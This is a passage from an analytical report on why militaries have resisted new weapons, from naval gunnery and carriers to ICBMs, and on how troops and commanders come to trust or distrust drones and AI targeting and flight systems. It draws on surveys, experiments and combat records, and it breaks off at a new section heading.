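While Sims was president of the Naval War College, officers there fought imaginary battles under rules based on real data. The games suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could put in the air at once. In 1925 Moffett gave command of the experimental carrier *Langley* to Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college. Reeves found ways to launch and land more aircraft, and by 1926 the Navy counted the ship as an operational unit.

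Jelonek, an Air Force colonel, later credited five policies with making aviation part of the Navy. Two were the war games and the career path. The other three were to show that aircraft strengthened the battleship's position rather than threatened it, to keep aviators familiar with surface ships, and to spread knowledge of aviation among other officers.

The change still came almost thirty years after Mustin's proposals. Van Tol dates the mature idea of the carrier as an independent strike force to 1944. Even late in the war, the Pacific Fleet's commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, was not a flyer. Time's *Clipped Wings* reported that the fleet's policy was to assign an airman as chief of staff to top combat admirals who did not fly.

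Britain had led the world in carriers, but the Royal Navy lost control of its aircraft to the Royal Air Force, where officers advanced by believing in the strategic bomber. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes the American, Japanese and British navies as having similar technology but differing in their institutional capacity to use it, which would make careers and organization the deciding factor. However, Britain also could not afford to replace its early carriers, whose size limited the aircraft they could fly. Van Tol doubts that the Royal Navy could have overcome this even with the right idea.

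### Missiles in an air force of bombers

Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the United States could have built an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) considerably earlier than it did. He blamed the Air Force's organization and its preference for bombers, much as Carl Builder later did. The most detailed reply is Gainor's dissertation, *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011), which draws on records Beard had not used.

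The Air Force's forerunner, the Army Air Forces, began a ballistic missile project called MX-774 in 1946 and cancelled it the following year when budgets fell. It kept the Snark, a jet-powered winged missile that looked like a fighter. The Air Force revived the ballistic missile in 1951 but still spent most of its missile money on winged designs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005).

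The strongest opposition to the ICBM came from Strategic Air Command, the bomber force led by General Curtis LeMay. In March 1953 his deputy, General Thomas Power, wrote that progress in crewed flight should always be a priority "regardless of the missile program". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* describes how General Thomas White, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, overrode LeMay in May 1954 and made the ICBM a top priority. The first American ICBM, the Atlas, entered service in September 1959. By 1964 the Air Force had as many ICBMs on alert as bombers.

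In the 1940s, the generals had sound technical reasons for their doubts about missiles. An early atomic bomb weighed five tons and was effective within about half a mile, while a missile flying 5,000 miles might land 75 miles from its target. In 1947 Power correctly predicted that subsonic bombers would do all long-range bombing for the next ten years.

The hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, largely solved the problems of warhead weight and accuracy. Scientists said they could build a warhead weighing as little as 1,500 pounds with the force of a million tons of TNT. The Air Force cut its required warhead weight from 8,000 pounds to 3,000, which allowed engineers to shorten the planned missile from 160 feet to 75. The more powerful warhead could also land farther from its target, so the permitted miss grew from 1,500 feet to between two and three miles. Gainor concludes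 that the program did not get priority until 1954 more because of warheads and engineering than because of pilots' reluctance.

He also explains why earlier historians thought otherwise. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 with a rocket built as an ICBM. Many Americans concluded they had lost a missile race, and historians looked for someone to blame. Later evidence suggests that both countries began work in earnest in the spring of 1954 and flew their first ICBMs three years later. The Soviet rocket was a poor weapon, and American satellite photographs in 1961 showed only about six Soviet ICBMs. The question isn't entirely settled, because Bernard Schriever, the general who managed the American program, always believed the Soviets had started well ahead.

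Beard and another historian, Robert Perry, had taken their explanation partly from Morison, likening the bomber generals to the officials who had rejected Sims. Gainor objects that Sims had a method ready for almost immediate use, while Atlas was still five years from service in 1954. He also notes that LeMay stopped opposing ICBMs in 1958, when the Air Force began the much better Minuteman. If LeMay simply could not accept a weapon without a pilot, he would have kept objecting.

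The choice of the winged Snark is better evidence of a cultural bias. Air Force officers thought of missiles as "pilotless aircraft" and assumed that winged ones had to come first. The historian John Lonnquest, whose work Gainor discusses, adds that rivalry between services was also a motive, because a wingless missile looked like an artillery shell, which strengthened the Army's claim to it. The Snark finally entered service in 1961 and lasted four months. The Air Force had put its money into the wrong missile, but this may not have delayed the ICBM by much, since a light enough warhead did not look feasible until 1952.

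### When doubt was justified

The Navy's QH-50 drone helicopter met resistance from pilots and also worked badly. In the late 1950s the Navy was updating old destroyers to hunt Soviet submarines, but their decks were too small for a full-size helicopter. *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* explains that the ships were also due to receive a new sonar, which was expected to detect submarines beyond the range of their anti-submarine rockets. A small drone was meant to fit on the decks and carry torpedoes that far. The manufacturer, Gyrodyne Helicopters, dates the drone's first free flight to August 1960.

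The Navy adopted the QH-50 drone helicopter quickly, putting it into service in 1962. It could carry two torpedoes or a nuclear depth bomb, and in Vietnam it sent back live television pictures so that ships could correct their gunfire. Roger Connor, a museum curator quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War*, says that naval aviators regarded it as a reckless intrusion on their airspace and that electronic faults and operators' mistakes caused heavy losses. The Navy had cancelled the program by 1971 because of its cost, and ships with enough room then used crewed helicopters.

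The drone had defenders inside the Navy. In a September 1970 letter published in Gyrodyne Helicopters' *How The Navy Failed DASH*, Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson urged the head of the Navy to find more uses for it. He pointed out that the United States had lost 4,060 crewed helicopters in Vietnam. That total is weak evidence without the hours flown, because crewed helicopters flew far more than the drone did, often under fire. A better argument for the drone is that its crashes killed no crew.

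Connor thinks dropping the QH-50 set back uncrewed helicopters by decades. Engineers had used its airframe in the 1960s to show that a drone could carry supplies, but American forces first used one for that job some forty years later, in Afghanistan. The Navy had left the QH-50 to part-time operators with little training, which probably increased the losses. Its record is therefore no guide to how a well-run program would have done, but an officer in 1968 had good reason to distrust the drone.

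Forbes had also compared the drone with tanks, but the British army's trouble with tanks between the world wars came partly from too much enthusiasm. It built armoured brigades almost entirely out of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry and artillery. The German army combined its tanks with other troops, and the British brigades performed poorly against it in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

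The political scientist Kendrick Kuo (2022) uses the British tank case in a dissertation on innovations that weaken the forces that adopt them. He thinks the danger is greatest when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service then relies on a new weapon to close the gap, and cuts older skills to free resources for it before anyone knows whether the weapon can replace them. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, calls the British army's doctrine at the time radical and notes that the army set up an Experimental Mechanized Force. Officers who held out for more infantry and guns would have seemed old-fashioned in 1930, but they would have been proved right by 1941.

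### What the histories leave out

These two cases are much less famous than Sims and his guns. RAND analyst Adam Grissom observed that scholars study only reforms that made forces more effective. Rosen looked hard for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and wrote that he had found none. Kuo disagrees, and one of his cases is the US Army's pentomic division, a 1950s reorganization meant for nuclear battlefields.

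Published histories of military innovation mostly cover cases in which resistance was a mistake. Ideas that succeed after being resisted make good stories, and bad ideas that officers quietly turn down leave little record.

Resistance can benefit an armed force overall even when it delays good ideas. In an invented example, a force resists 100 new ideas, of which 20 are good and 80 are bad. Delaying each good idea costs it $1 billion, and blocking each bad one saves it $500 million. The force loses $20 billion on the good ideas and saves $40 billion on the bad ones, a net gain of $20 billion, or $200 million per idea resisted.

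Suppose that historians write about 15 of the good ideas and 3 of the bad ones. Good ideas would then make up 83 percent of the resisted ideas in their books, although the true share was 20 percent. The losses in the books would total $15 billion and the savings $1.5 billion, for an average net loss of $750 million per idea. Even if every book were accurate, a reader would conclude that resistance had lost a great deal of money, when it had saved money overall.

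With these invented prices, resistance saves money whenever fewer than a third of the ideas are good. If half were good, resistance would cost $250 million an idea, but histories chosen in the same proportions would put the cost at about $930 million. Nobody knows the real proportions for military inventions, so we can't tell from the famous cases whether a service should have less resistance or more.

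Hindsight also makes the delay look longer, because historians who know that a weapon succeeded tend to measure from when someone first imagined it. The American officer Bradley Fiske put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892 and sketched the possibility of continuous aim. The Navy adopted the method 13 years after his sketch but seven years after Scott's discovery.

### How the resistance ended

The selection problem matters less for explaining how resistance ends, because a historian can trace that within a single case. In several of these cases, someone outside the service intervened. Roosevelt did so for gunnery, and Congress for aviators with the 1925 law. For missiles, Trevor Gardner, a civilian appointed in 1953, set up a committee of scientists to review the programs and recruited Schriever to run the ICBM program. Morison agreed with the naval thinker Alfred Thayer Mahan that no military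 service can reform itself. The carrier case only partly supports this view, since the Navy's own bureau and college did much of the work on carriers.

Senior officers with standing in the old order also mattered. Moffett had commanded a battleship, and White was a general in an air force that bomber officers dominated. After White became Chief of Staff in 1957, he made LeMay his deputy to quiet LeMay's criticism of missiles.

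Reformers could also present the new weapon as support for the old one. Hallgren found officers writing in a naval journal that aircraft extended the battleship's reach, and he recommends the same approach for drones. For example, he suggests telling Super Hornet pilots that the MQ-25 tanker drone will give them more flying hours and spare them refuelling duty. His evidence is thin, because some of those articles appeared after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had already shown the value of aircraft. This approach can also leave a new machine in a supporting role for years.

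Sometimes an organization found people with no stake in the old craft. Morison describes ten American companies that adopted a new steelmaking process between 1864 and 1871. Nine of them brought in experienced English workers, who gave their employers an early lead but then resisted every improvement. The tenth, Cambria, trained Pennsylvania farm boys, and by the end of the 1870s it was well ahead of the others. Cambria's success could have had other causes, but it fits the idea that skill itself can make people reluctant to change.

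In other cases, resistance eased because the technology improved. LeMay came to support the Minuteman missile, and more capable aircraft made the carrier a strike weapon. The other ways of overcoming resistance do not depend on whether an innovation works, so a president's order would have installed a useless gunsight just as fast.

Continuous-aim firing took seven years to go from the first working method to regular use. The ICBM took 13 years from the first project, and carriers took nearly 30 from Mustin's proposals. Resistance explains only part of each delay. Officials held up Sims's work on continuous-aim firing for about two years. The Air Force had no official ICBM project from 1947 to 1951, but it also had no warhead light enough for such a missile. The Navy waited years for aircraft that could sink ships, although it might have prepared for them faster.

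Even when resistance does cause a delay, the delay may matter less than it seems. The Signal (2025) reports that Matthew Tattar, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that armed forces copy and counter new weapons so quickly that the advantage of having them first soon disappears. If he is right, a service that can catch up could tolerate a delay of two or three years. Britain's navy had led the world in carriers, but after falling behind it lacked the money, ships and senior aviators to catch up.

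## Does distrust among those who fight slow the use of autonomy?

Many of the doubters in the older cases were officials and commanders with equipment or a branch to defend. Troops who depend on a machine in combat have a more direct reason to doubt it, because its mistakes can kill them.

People use the word "trust" for three things that do not always match: attitude, which is what someone says about a machine when asked; reliance, which is whether that person uses the machine when there is a choice; and permission, which is a commander's decision to allow the machine's use and on what terms. A soldier may tell a researcher that he prefers jets with a pilot aboard, then ask for a missile from a Reaper drone the next day because the Reaper is overhead and its missile is small enough for the job. If the enemy is very near, he can have the missile only if his commander explicitly accepts the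 danger. Distrust slows a machine's adoption only when it affects reliance or permission, and the distrust people express in surveys may affect neither.

### The people who call in air strikes

In 2014 and early 2015 the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American service members who help bring in air strikes for troops on the ground. The respondents were either joint terminal attack controllers, who clear aircraft to release weapons, or joint fires observers, who give the controllers information about targets. Macdonald and Schneider reasoned that these people, unlike pilots, had no career stake in crewed or uncrewed aircraft.

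The survey asked respondents whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone in different combat situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 percent preferred the crewed aircraft. When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63 percent did. In interviews, controllers said they would take one crewed A-10, a jet built for attacking ground targets, over ten A-10s flown by remote control.

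Macdonald and Schneider published these results in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017 and offered two explanations. A drone's camera shows its pilot a narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield, and controllers wanted a pilot who shared their danger. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that better drones would not solve the problem and that policymakers should reconsider their commitment to uncrewed aircraft. In CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), Paul Scharre agreed that the narrow view was a limitation but argued that the Pentagon should build better drones.

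In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) objected that most of the respondents had probably worked little with armed drones. Few armed drones were available outside special operations units before about 2010, and the Marines still had none of their own in 2018. Howard had been a controller in Iraq. He and Askonas compared the question about the A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he wanted ten horseless carriages or one horse. They expected distrust to fade as controllers gained experience with drones, and said this had already happened in special operations.

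Askonas and Howard also disputed the reasons controllers gave. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft on this kind of mission, so few respondents could have seen how a pilot in danger behaves. A remote pilot can ignore the risk to the aircraft and stay to help. Askonas and Howard counted one documented drone strike on American troops in those wars, against dozens by crewed aircraft. They admitted the comparison was inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. It can't show which kind was safer without the number of strikes each flew in support of troops.

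Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, replied that they had tried to explain controllers' perceptions and had never claimed those perceptions were accurate. They distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. They acknowledged that their data covered a single period, and they had recruited respondents partly through referrals from earlier ones.

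They also checked whether experience made a difference. On average, drones accounted for only 20 percent of the strikes that respondents had controlled. Respondents with an above-average share of drone strikes liked drones slightly more, but if experience had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 31 percent of the time. The share who preferred drones was twice as high among respondents with above-average contact with drone pilots, but if contact had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11 percent of the time. These results are too weak to show whether experience builds trust.

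### What the controllers did in combat

Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), most of whom had flown drones, compared the survey answers with combat records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They argued that controllers plainly trusted drones, if trust means willingness to use them. Strikes by the Air Force's main Predator and Reaper wing rose by 75 percent in 2015, during the war against the Islamic State. In the battle for the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. At Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40 percent of all coalition strikes.

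These figures show that stated distrust did not keep drones out of the missions where controllers had most strongly preferred a crewed aircraft. Controllers may still have preferred crewed aircraft but used drones in street fights because no other available aircraft had a weapon as small as the Reaper's missile. Across the region, drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties but made only 7 percent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. Distrust might explain part of that gap, but so might the Reaper's small payload. Drones helped find, track or mark the target in 81 percent of the Air Force's strikes, so people relied on them heavily for that work.

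Anderson and colleagues also found faults in the sample. Fires observers have no authority to clear a strike, and about half of the Marine controllers were themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, so some respondents did have a career interest. The biggest limitation for the question of autonomy is that a Reaper has a human pilot who talks to the controller by radio. The survey therefore measured trust in a distant person, and its results don't show whether controllers would trust an aircraft that chose its own targets.

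### When distrust is only caution

A simple calculation can help to separate reasonable caution from bias. Suppose that acting on a machine's recommendation brings a gain B when the recommendation is right and a loss L when it is wrong, and that doing nothing brings neither. If the machine is right with probability p, the average result of acting on it is

p × B − (1 − p) × L.

Relying on the machine pays when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives the condition

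p > L / (B + L).

If a wrong action is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, relying on a machine makes sense only when its chance of being right is above 19/20, or 95 percent. If a wrong action is only as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A soldier can therefore sensibly rely on a machine to sort supplies while refusing to let an equally reliable one choose targets.

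The 95 percent threshold resembles one that a senior officer gave Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko quotes the officer as wanting "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Under the rule, that officer treats a wrong strike as at least 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. The ratio is debatable, but a high standard is not by itself evidence of prejudice against machines.

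Someone is biased against a machine when they hold it to a higher standard than a person doing the same job. Suppose a target-recognition program is right 93 percent of the time, a human analyst is right 90 percent of the time, and the rule requires 95 percent accuracy for a strike. An officer who refuses to act on either identification is following the rule, but one who acts on the analyst's and rejects the program's is not. If a correct strike gains 1 and a wrong one loses 19, which makes 95 percent the break-even point, acting on the analyst's identifications loses an average of 1.0 per strike, while acting on the program's would lose 0.4.

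That officer may still have a defence, because a machine's mistakes can be worse than a person's. Every copy of a program can share a flaw, an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly, and it may be unclear who is responsible when the program kills the wrong people. These problems raise L, and an officer who relies on them should be able to say by how much.

A machine's reliability is also hard to know. To be 95 percent confident that a machine is at least 95 percent reliable, testers need 59 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials must resemble the real task. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes how American troops in Vietnam received M16 rifles with little training and no cleaning kits before anyone understood the rifle's flaws. Rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers had good reason to stop trusting them.

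### Trust that followed performance

F-16 pilots have come to accept a system that can take control of the aircraft from them. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out or lost track of which way is up. Such crashes had accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths. Older systems sounded a warning, but they also did so during safe low flying, and pilots learned to discount those warnings.

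In 2014 the Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

The reliance rule helps explain why false alarms matter so much for this kind of machine. Suppose one low manoeuvre in 100,000 would end in a crash, and a system prevents that crash but also intervenes in one of every 1,000 safe manoeuvres. In 100,000 manoeuvres, only one of its roughly 101 interventions would be justified, even though it would have judged 99.9 percent of manoeuvres correctly. Pilots should accept it only if a wrong intervention does less than a hundredth as much harm as a rescue does good. That is probably true in training, but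 in combat a sudden climb could expose the aircraft to missiles. The engineers therefore put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Air Force researchers interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control briefly to prevent a crash, and found that they generally accepted and trusted it. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the desert faster than sound until the system pulled it out. The system has saved at least ten aircraft since 2014. Pilots probably trusted it more easily because it saved their own lives and left the flying and fighting to them. An AI that flies the whole fight requires much more trust.

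DARPA tried to measure trust in that kind of AI in its Air Combat Evolution program, which began in 2019. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. DARPA planned for software to manoeuvre the aircraft while the pilot managed the wider battle, which works only if the pilot stops watching the software. In one flight experiment, researchers recorded where pilots looked, how they moved their heads, how hard they were working and how well they did other tasks while software appeared to control the aircraft. These measurements capture reliance better than a questionnaire, because a pilot may say he trusts the software but keep checking it. Researchers can also use them to look for overtrust, when a pilot stops checking too soon.

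In September 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard and never had to take over. This is good evidence that the software could fly safely under the test's rules, but the test pilots could disconnect it and faced less risk than a squadron would in combat.

Pilots may also need to trust several machines at once. One faulty machine can lower people's trust in the good ones beside it, a danger known as the pull-down effect. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which one unreliable drone wingman did not significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust. The sample was small, and Lyons, one of the researchers, warned against relying on a single study.

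Air Force leaders have nonetheless expected resistance to AI-flown wingmen. Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft* quotes Andrew Hunter, then the service's head of acquisition, as saying that overcoming cultural barriers takes strong leadership support.

### What service members say about AI

Surveys show that service members' attitudes depend heavily on how much the machine does by itself. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 Australian officer cadets about deploying beside robots in combat. Most were willing when a human controlled every function, or when the robot performed only some preprogrammed tasks. The share willing fell to 51.7 percent when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area. When it could use force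 independently, most cadets were unwilling or unsure.

Fifty percent of Air Force cadets were unwilling to serve beside the most independent robots, compared with 42 percent of Navy cadets. The cadets had trained mostly together, with little time to absorb their own services' cultures, so Galliott and Wyatt concluded that something else must have contributed to the difference. Young people may choose a service partly because they already share some of its attitudes, in which case a difference found in a survey can come from who joins each service rather than from its culture.

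Lushenko's experiment can separate distrust of autonomy from distrust of inaccuracy. In October 2023 he asked senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the US Army used a new AI system. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer rated nine versions of the system. Lushenko randomly and independently varied features such as precision, purpose, degree of human control and expected casualties, so he could estimate each one's effect on trust.

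The officers' answers mostly fit the reliance rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It fell to 0.47 for systems expected to kill the most civilians. But the officers also trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems that shared control with a human, at 0.59 compared with 0.68. The autonomous systems were on average just as precise, so doubts about accuracy can't explain the difference. Concern about accountability might explain it, and so might a dislike of machines that act alone.

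In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 college students training to become officers. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. This is consistent with the rule, because a larger gain lowers the threshold. If B rises from 1 to 5 while L stays at 19, the threshold drops from 95 to 79 percent. The students may also have given less thought to the losses, but we can't tell from his results which explanation is right.

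Israeli personnel leaned towards distrust in a more realistic test. *Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments with 2,015 service members and a rebuilt military targeting program, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a machine's advice even when they should accept it. The aversion was greatest when a strike might kill many civilians, and it shrank when the program explained its recommendations. Extra caution over civilians fits the reliance rule, because a mistake does more harm. But according to a reader's summary of the paper under the post, participants compared AI with human analysts and preferred the humans, which looks more like bias. An explanation can reduce that bias and also give people a reason to reject a bad recommendation.

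Attitudes can also stay divided while use grows quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff commercial AI tools, and put up posters encouraging their use. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* described a mixed reception after the first week. Within about two months the site had more than a million users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. These are office tools, so a wrong answer usually does little harm, and people can try them without trusting them much.

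### Trusting a machine too much

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Both men in the Tornado died. On 2 April the Patriot system mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile, and the Hornet's pilot died.

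A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews had some reason to trust it, since the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But that record was little evidence of whether the Patriot could recognize a friendly aircraft. Calibrated trust would have meant relying on the system against missiles and closely checking its identification of aircraft.

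Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm has sounded. Militaries have also suffered from the opposite error, trusting a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

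In an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military targets. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers resemble the public, a short introduction to AI could therefore make overtrust worse.

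In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to accept a wrong answer from the machine and paid more attention to its confidence level. Cadets were about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences from AI, but 88 percent of them saw strong benefits in it, compared with 73 percent of the public.

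Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their comparison leaves other explanations open. The cadets were American, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also answered about two years after the experiment with the public appeared, so they had more time to learn from everyday chatbots how often AI is wrong. They did the task as a survey for a small amount of course credit, without the fear and fatigue of the crew on the *Vincennes*.

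Reliability alone does not prevent overtrust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. People stop looking for mistakes when they rarely find any. If a commander waits until a system is more than 95 percent accurate before relying on it, its operators may therefore no longer notice the errors it still makes.

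Faster targeting is harder for people to check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Washington about this danger. Steckler writes that American officers using an AI targeting system called Maven went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. Checking each of 5,000 targets for one minute would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. If, for illustration, 5 percent of those strikes had followed wrong recommendations that nobody caught, about 650 would have hit the wrong thing.

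How much operators check a system's suggestions depends largely on what their commanders permit. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that suggested suspected fighters as targets in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to approve each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators' own trust in the program mattered less than the commanders' decision, because a cautious operator can slow a single strike, while the required level of confidence affects every strike made under it.

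Much of the distrust that could slow autonomy would therefore have to come from people who will never operate the machine. F-16 pilots learned whether to trust their collision-avoidance system by using it, but operators cannot do that if commanders refuse permission. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) describes the same problem in the Air Force's plans for AI agents, where making leaders and operators comfortable with the agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

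## When does the resistance give way?

Commanders can keep a working machine idle by refusing permission to use it, but their superiors or the pressure of war can force them to give way. An American defense secretary pushed the Air Force into flying many more drones, and soldiers at the front pushed Ukraine's leaders into accepting small attack drones they had doubted. Neither push produced much autonomy, because the drones that spread were mostly simple and flown by people.

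### Gates and the Air Force

In 1992, as CIA director, Robert Gates proposed that the agency develop advanced surveillance drones with the Air Force. According to his memoir, which Grant cites, the Air Force was not interested because people joined it to fly airplanes, and drones had no pilot. Gates became defense secretary in 2006 and thought the attitude had not changed, although troops in Iraq and Afghanistan now wanted drones overhead.

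In mid-2007 the Air Force was running eight round-the-clock Predator patrols, each with six crews, or about 80 people. Gates demanded plans for 18 patrols within a year, and later for 60 using several types of drone. He added $2 billion to the service's budget to pay for 50 of those patrols. In June 2008 he dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general, mainly over failures in handling nuclear weapons but also out of frustration over drones and fighter purchases. Gates had been pressing for about a year by then, so the effect of the dismissals is hard to separate from that of the money and the targets.

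At the 2007 staffing level, 60 patrols would have needed 4,800 people instead of 640. That demand helps explain why the Air Force filled its drone posts so hastily.

The pressure also favoured drones that were already available. Grant found that the services expanded their drone fleets after 2008 but adopted mostly simple models. Air Force officers dismissed the Predator as a "one trick pony", useful only in permissive airspace, and the service kept only the larger and better armed Reaper. One drone officer told Grant that it took about ten years for other pilots to respect the two aircraft.

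Grant thinks Gates put too much weight on culture. Ronald Fogleman, the general who won control of the Predator for the Air Force in the 1990s, was a fighter pilot, and so was John Jumper, who backed arming it. Planners also did not know how long the extra patrols would be needed, because troop levels in both wars kept changing with domestic politics. Even so, Grant concludes that the Air Force moved too slowly for wartime and that civilians had to intervene.

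Congress had already tried a more ambitious order without success. A defense law for 2001 set a goal of making one-third of the force for striking deep behind enemy lines uncrewed. The services then rejected the drones best suited to that job. Gates had advantages that Congress lacked, including a drone that already worked and a war in which it was needed.

### Demand from the front in Ukraine

Ukraine's leaders at first resisted the small video-steered drones, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, that now make up most of its fleet. They later resisted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which connects them to their pilots where an enemy would jam a radio link. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that both had seemed too low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage while these doubts lasted. Demand from Ukrainian units, which needed the drones to avoid losing more ground,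 eventually overrode the doubts.

That account comes from one analyst, and it differs from the explanation that pilots were protecting their status. The leaders seem to have undervalued crude, cheap machines, and better careers for drone crews would not have corrected that error.

Ukraine now makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. It has cut testing and approval for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that his side did not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

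The war has done much more to overcome resistance to drones than to replace their pilots. By August 2026 some small drones could navigate without satellites, but all uncrewed systems still had human pilots, and many needed a crew. Pilots also still controlled swarms, in which drones communicate and coordinate with each other. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated".

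Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, because humans outperformed the available autonomous systems. A soldier needs about three months of training to become minimally effective with an FPV drone. A country this short of trained people has a strong reason to use autonomous systems that work, so the continued demand for pilots is good evidence that technology, not culture, is now the main limit on deployment there.

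Combat can also make commanders more cautious. When the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in battle. Steckler blames the Navy for not providing the doctrine and training that would have built trust. The captain may also have been right not to change his ship's software in the middle of a fight.

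### The Pentagon's directives of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up weapons purchases and promote American drones. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon abolished its notoriously slow formal process for approving requirements. It also replaced separate program offices with executives who each control a group of related weapons. The division of responsibilities among those offices had hindered the Replicator drone program.

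The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program offers more than $1 billion in contracts. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner, beat American companies to win the first phase with a fibre-optic drone, a type that Ukraine's leaders had once doubted. The drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". The strategy asks the services to reinvent how they operate as well as add AI to their existing work. In Wilson's terms, this is a change in core tasks, the kind of innovation organizations resist most.

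Steckler doubts that orders alone can overcome this resistance. The chain of command can send a weapon to a unit, but the unit can leave it unused, as Apache squadrons did with their Shadow drones. He thinks persuading hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that new technology will help them could take years. Abolishing the approval process also leaves the same officers judging what their service needs.

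The drive for speed has had drawbacks. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce that year, including people who understood how to buy and certify weapons. Steckler warns that without the old requirements process, companies may not know what to build. Some opposition comes from outside the military, as in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

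### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

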